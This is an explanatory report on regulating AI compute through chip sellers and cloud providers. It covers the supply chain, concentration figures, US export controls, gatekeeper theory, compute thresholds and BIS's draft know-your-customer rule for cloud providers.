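# Duties on chip sellers and cloud providers in the regulation of AI computing power

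## Who supplies AI computing power, and whom the law binds now

Companies train and run advanced AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. A few firms design those chips, one firm makes nearly all of them, and some of the best-known developers of AI models own hardly any. These developers rent computing power, or "compute", from cloud providers, which fill data centres with chips and sell the use of them over a network. A government that wants to influence AI development can therefore place duties on the developers or on their suppliers, meaning the chip sellers and cloud providers. Suppliers can be required to check who their customers are, report very large uses of compute, track chips after a sale, and secure or cut off access. Some of these duties already exist in US export law, and others are still proposals.

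### From designer to end user

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips but does not make them. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that Nvidia sends the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or maker of chips to other companies' designs. TSMC depends on suppliers of its own. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that draw the finest features on the silicon. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the processor in a single package.

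TSMC knows its client and the client's design in great detail. It has much less reason to know who will use the finished chip, because another company later sells the chip to the final customer under its own contract.

The chip then usually goes to a server maker, which mounts it in a machine with other chips, memory and networking equipment. This step matters for any duty to know one's customer. Nvidia and its competitors record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that those customers can be server assemblers rather than the companies that will deploy the chips. Nvidia may well know more than the name on its invoice, particularly about its largest buyers, but for a small order the server maker is the one with the buyer's name and delivery address, and it has to ask whether the buyer plans to use the machines or resell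 them.

The data-centre owner comes next, providing the building, electricity and cooling. Ownership at this stage can be hard to determine. Epoch AI notes that a technology company may own its chips jointly with a data-centre developer or outside investors, often through a company set up for the purpose, and may also pledge them as loan collateral.

At most points in the supply chain, a company knows its direct customers fairly well but knows little about their customers. A cloud provider may own the data centre it uses or be a tenant there. It may also rent computing power from another cloud provider. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft obtains some of its compute from "neoclouds", younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and rents it on to its own customers. The neocloud then knows Microsoft, but only Microsoft knows the developer. The developer trains a model and offers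 it to end users, whose requests go to the developer or whichever company hosts the model. Nvidia, several contracts removed from the end users, has no ordinary way to observe those requests.

### Four things a supplier can sell

Suppliers deal with customers in four main ways, which differ in who holds the chips and in what the supplier can observe.

| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | What the customer gets | What the supplier can ordinarily observe |
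|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of chips or servers | The customer | The hardware itself | The buyer's identity, the delivery address and the stated use; very little after delivery |
| Colocation | The customer, in someone else's building | Space, power, cooling and a network connection | The tenant's identity, the power it draws and the volume of its network traffic |
| Rental of chips by the hour | The cloud provider | Control of the machines for a period | The account, the bill, the number of chips and how hard they work |
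| Access to a finished model | The developer or a host | The model's answers | Requests and answers, subject to the host's privacy terms |

"Infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) is the industry's term for renting out raw computing power, mainly by the hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest academic case for placing duties on cloud providers. It defines compute providers as those who give customers enough control of the hardware to decide what to run, which excludes services that offer only a ready-made model. Customers of those services mostly work with what the model's developer built, whereas a customer who rents ten thousand chips can train a new model.

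The same authors conclude that a cloud provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Without direct access to a customer's code and data, the provider cannot check what data went into a training run or whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities. A colocation landlord can check even less, because the tenant owns the machines and the landlord normally has no account on them.

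Many companies fit more than one row of the table. Google designs its own AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), owns data centres, rents out chips, develops the Gemini models and hosts other developers' models for its cloud customers. A duty that applied only to dealings with outside customers would miss the compute that Google assigns to its own researchers. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by classing a large training run as internal use.

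### How concentrated each step is

A new chip can do many times the work of an old one, so counting chips is a poor way to compare companies. Engineers instead count floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Epoch AI converts the speeds of different chips into "H100-equivalents", named after a 2022 Nvidia chip, and most of the figures below use that unit.

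Nvidia leads AI chip design by a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers, and that its chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market at about 70%, but cites a projection that servers with custom chips, such as those Google and Amazon design for themselves, will reach 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

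Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those in phones and laptops, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre manufacturing capacity and essentially all capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processor and memory. Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together bought more than 90% of CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. If Nvidia loses market share to Google's and Amazon's designs, chip design becomes less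 concentrated, but TSMC's position hardly changes because it makes those chips too.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google alone had about a quarter of the total. All except Meta rent out chips on a large scale. Meta has no cloud division and is a customer of Google and the cloud company CoreWeave.

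Who uses the compute is another matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
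| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory mainly use their parent companies' chips. SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI, trains its own models, but in 2026 it also agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

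Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, systems that select posts and advertisements on social media, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. A cloud provider that had to examine every AI customer would therefore spend much of its effort on customers who are not close to training a leading model.

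These ownership and usage figures come largely from one organisation, which builds them from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The ownership data also leave out chips smuggled into China. The exact percentages could change considerably, but only a very large error would overturn the finding that a handful of companies own most AI compute.

### Whom the law addresses

Laws written for AI safety mostly put their duties on developers. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, a class the Act presumes to begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, must also assess and reduce risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents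 to the state, and the largest of those developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar publication and incident-reporting duties on large developers. Illinois' SB 315 is also directed at developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A company that only sells chips or rents them out is not a developer under these laws, but one that also trains models, such as Google, has duties for those models.

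The law binds suppliers mainly through export controls. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For certain goods, destinations and customers, the EAR require exporters to get a licence from BIS before shipping. BIS can grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the shorter bit length cancels the gain, so a seller cannot change the rating by quoting a different number format. A seller can work out TPP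 from a specification sheet before a sale. The total FLOP in the developer laws is harder for a supplier to use because it accumulates only during the customer's training run.

The customer's nationality matters as well as the destination. In October 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The change was meant to stop companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries. BIS has revised the controls repeatedly since then, most recently in November 2026, when it added licence requirements for certain advanced computing items bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

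Several of these rules apply only if the supplier has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so declining to ask does not protect a seller. A seller that finds a red flag (a warning sign about the customer or the order) must resolve it before proceeding. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the example of a foreign data centre that cannot or will not provide enough information about its checks on its own customers. These are called "know your customer" (KYC) checks, after a banking term, and they establish who a customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it intends to do with the service.

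Renting out chips was long outside the EAR because BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in a third country. BIS narrowed that gap with its remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. The rule puts obligations on hardware sellers and on the data-centre operators who hold the chips after export, including operators outside the United States.

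Even with that rule, export control depends on where the chips go, who the customer is and whether the use is one of a few prohibited kinds. The licence requirements for AI chips do not depend on whether a developer has tested its model or published a safety plan. An American developer that rents a hundred thousand chips in an American data centre generally does not need an export licence.

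## Why regulate suppliers as well as developers

An American developer that needs no export licence may still have duties under a law such as California's SB 53. Such laws rely heavily on developers' own reports. Heim and colleagues warn that these reports may be unreliable because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. They also warn that governments have few practical ways to detect violations. A supplier could give regulators a second source of information. If the law went further, the supplier could also refuse to serve a developer that broke the rules. Lawyers and economists debated when to involve third parties in this way long before AI became a concern.

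### The theory of gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold someone responsible for failing to stop another person's wrongdoing. He used "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. A typical gatekeeper is an accountant who did not plan a company's fraud but can make it hard for the company to raise money by refusing to sign its false accounts.

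Kraakman set four conditions for this kind of liability, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied to internet companies:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoer.
- The third party has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct.
- The third party can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other sellers offer.
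- Legal rules can induce the third party to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Simple arithmetic shows why a penalty may not deter. A developer that cares only about money will break a rule when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain:

*p* × min(*F*, *W*) < *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities detect the violation and win their case, *F* is the fine set by law, *W* is the wealth they can seize, and *G* is the developer's gain. The collectable fine is the smaller of *F* and *W*.

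Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from a forbidden training run, the chance of detection is 10%, and the authorities could seize $200 million. The expected penalty is $20 million, so the violation is still profitable. Raising the legal fine from $1 billion to $10 billion makes no difference, because the authorities can still collect only $200 million. The chance of detection is low if the developer is hidden, and the amount the authorities can seize is low if it is abroad or has few assets.

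A cloud provider can change this result by reporting large training runs. If its reports raise the chance of detection to 60%, the expected penalty becomes $120 million and the violation is no longer profitable. If the provider instead refuses to rent out the chips, the violation would still be profitable, but the developer lacks the means to commit it. Neither measure works if the developer can use another supplier that has no such duty.

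Fines are more likely to work on a large developer based in California, which the authorities can identify and which has plenty to lose. But no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so even a rich developer may take too little care. The inequality supports supplier duties most clearly for developers that the authorities do not know about or cannot reach. Nobody has a reliable count of these developers. Few organisations can afford a leading training run, but the smuggling of chips into China suggests that some large users are missing from the usual statistics.

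### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as computing power, and a government could try to control any of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the most practical choice because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies supply it. The co-authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which policies would be desirable.

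Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling and storage, since each eight-chip machine uses about 10.2 kilowatts. The owner also needs a large building, a grid connection and permits. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who found the building still would not know which models run in it.

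Chips are "excludable", meaning that their holder can stop others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting the network or the power. A chip that is busy with one customer's work is also unavailable to other customers. Published data and algorithms have neither quality, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government, for example, tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

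Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed. A research team's ability has no similar unit. Citation counts, for example, vary between fields and favour older researchers. Governments also have good civil liberties reasons not to control where scientists work.

The positions of TSMC and Nvidia described above show that supply is concentrated. The table gives the ratings by Sastry and colleagues, which are their judgements rather than measurements.

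| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The low ratings for trained models matter because most product regulation applies to finished products. Sastry and colleagues expect AI regulation to cover finished models too, but think that regulating them alone would be inadequate. A single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so a thief, or someone who downloaded the model legally, could run it unnoticed. Some harms depend little on how widely a company deploys its model. One user could obtain the design of a new pathogen and pass it on, or a developer could run a dangerous model internally and never release it.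 Training a leading model takes far more chips than running one copy, so a government has a better chance of noticing the training. Sastry and colleagues compare regulating chips as well as models to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemical weapons and certain of their ingredients.

### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues apply the argument to cloud providers, which they want to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Each role builds on work providers already do to bill customers or protect data centres.

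As a securer, a cloud provider protects its customers' models from theft and sabotage. Providers already guard their buildings, update the software built into their hardware, run firewalls and keep customers' work separate. Heim and colleagues think that, if customers also invest in security, these measures are likely to stop opportunistic attackers but not well-funded, persistent experts. A law could require more, as US rules already do for data centres that handle health and defence data. The customer would remain responsible for its own staff, passwords and software.

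Record keeping requires the least change. A provider already has to know who rented which machines and for how long in order to bill them, and it tracks performance to show that it delivered the promised service. Heim and colleagues would require it to retain some of this information. After an incident, investigators could use the records to trace a model to the company that trained it. The provider would usually share the records only in response to a warrant or another lawful request, although a regulator might demand automatic reports of very large training runs.

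Verification means checking what a customer claims. A developer might say that it trained several models, each too small to trigger a reporting duty. The cloud provider can compare this with its usage data, which may point to one long run on the same group of machines. Heim and colleagues believe providers can probably recognise large training runs and estimate how many operations they used. Providers cannot see the developer's training data or safety tests. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks instead of continuous monitoring for lower-risk customers.

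A cloud provider can enforce rules by limiting or withdrawing a customer's access to chips. It already has the technical means to suspend an account, and its terms of service allow it to do so. A law could require the provider to withhold chips until a developer proves it has told the government about a planned training run. The provider could also slow a job or reduce the number of chips during an investigation. Switching off one dangerous model without interrupting the customer's other work is much harder, because the provider would have to see which model was running.

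Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn people away; and chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. A cloud provider can act as a whistleblower by reporting a training run, or as a bouncer by suspending an account. Its role as a chaperone would be limited, because it does not normally read a client's code the way an auditor reads a client's books. A chip seller is mainly a bouncer, because after delivery it has little to report and cannot switch off an ordinary chip.

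### How well suppliers meet Kraakman's conditions

Whether penalties can deter misconduct depends on the developer, so this consideration applies equally to chip sellers and cloud providers. The case for regulating suppliers is strongest in export control, where US law clearly restricts certain buyers' access to chips and many of those buyers are beyond the reach of American courts. AI safety law forbids less, so there is less misconduct for suppliers to help prevent. The state laws described earlier mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A cloud provider could help expose a developer that concealed a model covered by those laws, but it could not enforce safety standards that the law does not set.

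Suppliers have weak incentives to take precautions on their own. They earn money from each sale or rental, while most of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people. Some cloud providers also have partnerships with the developers they would have to police, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Security is a partial exception, since customers want it and will pay for it. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, report that an early US attempt to write identity-check rules for cloud providers stalled amid industry pushback. This suggests that many providers would not have adopted such checks voluntarily, or at least not in the form the government wanted.

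Chip sellers and cloud providers differ most in how reliably they can prevent misconduct. If Nvidia refuses a buyer, that buyer has few other sources of leading chips, because most of the alternatives also come from TSMC and a handful of designers. But Nvidia loses most of its control once it sells a chip, and a lawful buyer can resell it. A cloud provider keeps control while the customer rents, and can withdraw access during a training run. However, the customer can move to another provider, perhaps in another country, or split the work among several. Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. A developer with its own chips avoids cloud providers entirely. Rules covering both groups would close some of these gaps, particularly if chip sellers had to ask whether the cloud companies buying their chips checked their own customers.

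Suppliers can find out some facts more easily than others. A chip seller can establish a buyer's name, owner and delivery address with fairly little effort, but finding out where the chip is two years later takes considerably more. A cloud provider already measures use, and it can limit closer checks to customers that rent enough chips to train a leading model, but it has no easy way to find out what the model can do. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, which here would include delays for ordinary customers and some loss of confidentiality. A high threshold reduces this burden because most customers fall below it.

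Cloud providers fit Kraakman's conditions well when their duty is to keep records, but less well when they must judge what is safe. Chip sellers are well placed to refuse a sale if they can identify the real buyer.

### What suppliers cannot see

Much of the possible harm from AI depends on what people do with a finished model. They might use it to find security flaws to repair, or to break into a hospital's computers. A company that rents out chips does not ordinarily see which, and a chip seller such as Nvidia sees even less of how its chips are used. Critics can reasonably ask why the law should make suppliers answer for conduct they cannot observe.

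Sastry and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that a specialised model with dangerous abilities may need little compute and that small deployments are hard to find. *Fine-tuning*, or further training of an existing model, poses a similar problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Someone who downloaded a capable model and trained it to ignore its safety instructions would probably not stand out in a cloud provider's billing records.

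Supporters of supplier duties answer that a supplier only has to identify the few customers that could train a leading model, not judge how people use it. A regulator can then question those customers before they release the model. This is a good answer for large training runs, but it does not help with small modified models. For those, governments would need rules for the developers that release models and the people who misuse them.

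Developers may also object that they know their own models best, since they choose the training data, run the safety tests and see the results. In January 2024 the US government proposed making cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs. Allison and Triolo expected the providers to rely on their customers for much of the information. A provider can see heavy use of computing capacity, but it would have to ask the customer about safety tests and past security breaches. Allison and Triolo also doubted whether the data would be enough for officials to assess the risk.

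A cloud provider can compare the amount of compute a developer declares with its own records, which the developer does not control. If the provider only forwards the developer's answers, it adds little when the developer lies. Heim and colleagues say that supplier duties should complement the regulation of developers, not replace it. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their national governments, and that American cloud companies confirm the report exists without routinely passing on its contents. The developer would still provide the technical information, but would find it harder to leave out a whole training run.

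### Whether infrastructure should be neutral

A further objection is that companies selling general-purpose infrastructure should serve all lawful customers alike and leave law enforcement to the state. Early internet law in the United States gives this view some support. Zittrain writes that courts and legislators were long reluctant to impose duties on online intermediaries when those duties would harm innocent activity, and he credits this restraint with allowing the internet to thrive.

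Two US court cases show how a badly designed duty can discourage companies from monitoring their services. In 1991, a court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop and did not hold it liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter, because it had no reason to know what the newsletter said. In 1995, another court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher, with greater responsibility for its users' posts, because it had tried to screen out objectionable material. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive as a result. Congress changed the law the following year. Cloud providers could have a similar reason to avoid checking their customers if they were liable only for what voluntary checks revealed. A duty to carry out specified checks avoids this problem, and the "knowledge" standard in US export rules reduces it because it covers deliberate ignorance.

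Other writers worry more about the power that such duties give to private companies. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticises traditional gatekeeper theory for concentrating on the misconduct of the people whom gatekeepers control and paying little attention to their rights. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, studies laws that require companies to inspect and discipline their business partners. He sees these laws as promising tools for regulators with few resources, but warns that poor design would create "unaccountable authority". If a cloud provider suspended a developer by mistake, the developer could lose months of work and might have no right to a hearing.

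Foreign governments have a related concern, because most of the largest cloud providers are American. Allison and Triolo cite a group of French AI experts who told President Emmanuel Macron that US plans for identity checks and reporting raised privacy and trade-secret concerns. The group also feared that the plans could slow AI development in other countries and "reinforce American dominance".

Heim and colleagues respond that many intermediaries already have public duties. Airlines verify passengers' identities, telephone companies in some countries retain records, and banks check their customers. Cloud providers have legal duties concerning child sexual abuse material and personal data protection. Heim and colleagues also limit their proposal to a few corporate customers with very large workloads. Zittrain and Laidlaw were writing mainly about companies that control access to speech and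 information, and a duty to record how many chips a customer rents interferes much less with expression than a duty to examine posts. Their concerns apply more strongly to suspension, where a wrong decision can stop lawful work, than to record keeping.

### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Many proposals use total training compute to decide which customers or models deserve attention. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that this is a mistake because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Among her examples of small models that outperform much larger ones is Aya 23 8B, which easily beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Better data and training methods can make up for a smaller size. Developers can also improve a finished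 model's answers by using more compute each time it runs, which a threshold based on training compute does not capture.

Hooker adds that governments never justified their thresholds, which were 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, appear in models far below either threshold. The rules also left room for manipulation because they did not say precisely which operations count. She recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of performance.

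Hooker led the research group Cohere For AI, whose parent company, Cohere, made a similar case to governments. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds*, which refers to her essay, recommends dynamic thresholds, clearer rules for counting FLOP and other ways of selecting models for scrutiny. Cohere has a commercial interest in the outcome because it develops models, including some of the small ones in Hooker's examples, though this does not make its technical points wrong. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers another reason to find methods that use less compute.

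Hooker's comparisons between models weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they first appear to. Many compare a newer small model with an older large one, which shows that methods improve over time, not that extra compute is useless to a developer using the latest methods. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of compute, since training a small model on enough data can use a great deal. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in the GPT-4 period, makes the narrower claim that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If new dangers appear first in the leading models, a threshold can still help a regulator find them, even though some large models will be harmless and some small ones will be dangerous.

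Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds but describe compute as one tool among many, which they want regulators to combine with tests of what a model can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and treats them as a way to select models for evaluation, reporting and monitoring. Neither paper claims that a model becomes dangerous at a particular number of operations.

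A fixed threshold becomes less selective over time, even as a first filter. In 2024, Hooker criticised the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP partly because no deployed model then met it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The paper warns that this many models could strain regulators and burden a growing group of developers. A regulator could raise the threshold, but by then efficiency improvements might allow smaller training runs to produce models with dangerous abilities.

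The proxy problem is harder to solve for suppliers than for developers. A law on developers can replace a compute threshold with a test of the model's abilities, because the developer has the model and can test it. A cloud provider usually has only usage data. Counting the compute a customer uses to run models, as well as to train them, would address part of Hooker's criticism, but a popular, harmless chatbot would also produce a very high total. A reporting duty for cloud providers will therefore probably have to start from the amount of compute, and the developer or the regulator would then test the models identified in the reports.

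## Identity checks on cloud customers

A record of heavy computing use helps a regulator only if the cloud provider knows who the customer is. When the US Commerce Department asked in 2021 what information providers collected before opening an account, respondents described no common practice, though providers normally required an email address and a payment method. A customer can supply both without revealing who owns the company or where its staff work.

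Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would fill this gap. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a detailed rule for them, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. The draft sets out what a provider would have to ask, check, store and report, but BIS appears never to have finalised it.

### From hackers to AI developers

The plan for identity checks began as a measure against hacking. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records through the courts. Some rented through foreign resellers of cloud capacity, which might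 not keep track of their customers' identities. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice published that September to gather suggestions, drew 21 comments.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, called for further rules that would make foreign resellers verify their own customers' identities and make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. BIS combined the requirements of both orders in one proposal.

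BIS set no minimum size in the identity rules because hackers need little computing power. The draft rules covered small virtual servers, proxy services, content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their users) and even free trials. A foreign student renting one small server would have had to supply the same basic information as a foreign company renting 10,000 AI chips.

### What a check would involve

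Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 AI chips from an American cloud provider. Under the draft, the provider would first check whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were "US persons". A beneficial owner is an individual who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. US persons include American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. If the customer and every owner were US persons, the provider would not need to check further.

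Ownership matters because a foreign group can easily register a company in the United States. A provider could then detect the foreign interest only from the owners' names, and the 25% test could miss them. If five foreign investors each held 20% of a company with an American chief executive, none would meet the test, and the provider would have to decide whether any of them had "substantial control". BIS asked the public what that term should mean.

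The Singapore company would next submit:

- its business name, and any other names it trades under
- its main address, its country of incorporation and the places from which it will use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners
- its means of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address
- an email address and a telephone number

The provider would also record the IP addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each connection. It would collect the same kinds of information about foreign beneficial owners. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

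The provider would have to verify these details before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. For example, it might inspect a certificate of incorporation and the owners' passports, or compare the company's details with a public register. BIS also expected providers to check customers against government lists of known malicious hackers.

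If the usual methods failed to verify a customer's identity or made the provider suspicious, the provider would seek more information about the people behind the account, including those who sign for it. Each provider would need written rules on when to refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued and when to close an account that remained unverified. It would also need a remedy for legitimate customers who failed the check. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically check that its information was still accurate.

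The provider would keep the customer's details, a copy or description of each document it relied on, the results of its checks and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. It would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Within the company, only employees who needed the records could see them. One stated purpose of the records was to help law enforcement agencies that asked for them, but BIS would not routinely receive each customer's file.

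The list does not include the customer's planned use of the chips. A front company with genuine documents and a cooperative owner could pass the checks, and some commenters in 2021 expected hackers to be skilled enough to avoid identification. The records would be more useful after an incident, when investigators already had an account to trace.

### Resellers, exemptions and enforcement

Under the draft, an American provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own identity programmes to the same minimum standards. If BIS asked for a reseller's written programme, the provider would have ten days to supply it. If there was evidence that a reseller had failed to run its programme, the provider would have to start closing the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

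This would make American providers responsible for enforcing the rules abroad. They have some leverage, since resellers need their computing capacity to operate. However, a provider could check a reseller's written procedures much more easily than whether its staff followed them. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers existed because providers treat that information as confidential.

BIS also excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries from its definition of a US provider. Several companies and associations had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond the executive order. A customer of one of these subsidiaries might therefore have escaped the checks, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller of its parent's service.

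Every year, providers would certify to BIS that their programmes met the rules. They would describe the tools they used to verify customers and detect malicious activity, list their foreign resellers and state how many foreign accounts remained unverified. For each of those accounts, they would give a date for ending service if verification kept failing. New providers would have to certify before serving any foreign customer. BIS could choose providers for closer assessment and request audits.

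A provider could avoid most of these requirements by applying for an exemption. It would need a programme to detect and respond to signs of abuse, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or warnings from victims of fraud. The Commerce Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding, and would consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators. An exempt provider would rely less on identity checks and more on watching customers' behaviour. This might work better against hacking than a passport check, but it also gives providers a reason to monitor customers more closely.

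Besides requiring identity checks, the draft would let the Commerce Secretary impose "special measures" banning or restricting accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a foreign country where a significant number of people used or resold American cloud services for hacking. Each measure would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, which is a long time given that hackers can quickly move to other servers, as BIS itself observed.

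A violation could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could lead to criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### What BIS expected the checks to cost

BIS estimated that the whole proposal would cost American companies between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The table gives the breakdown when BIS spreads the one-off costs over ten years at a 7% discount rate.

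| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing an identity programme | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
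| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate starts from 25 cloud providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud services. In both columns, companies spend slightly more on updating their written programmes than on checking customers.

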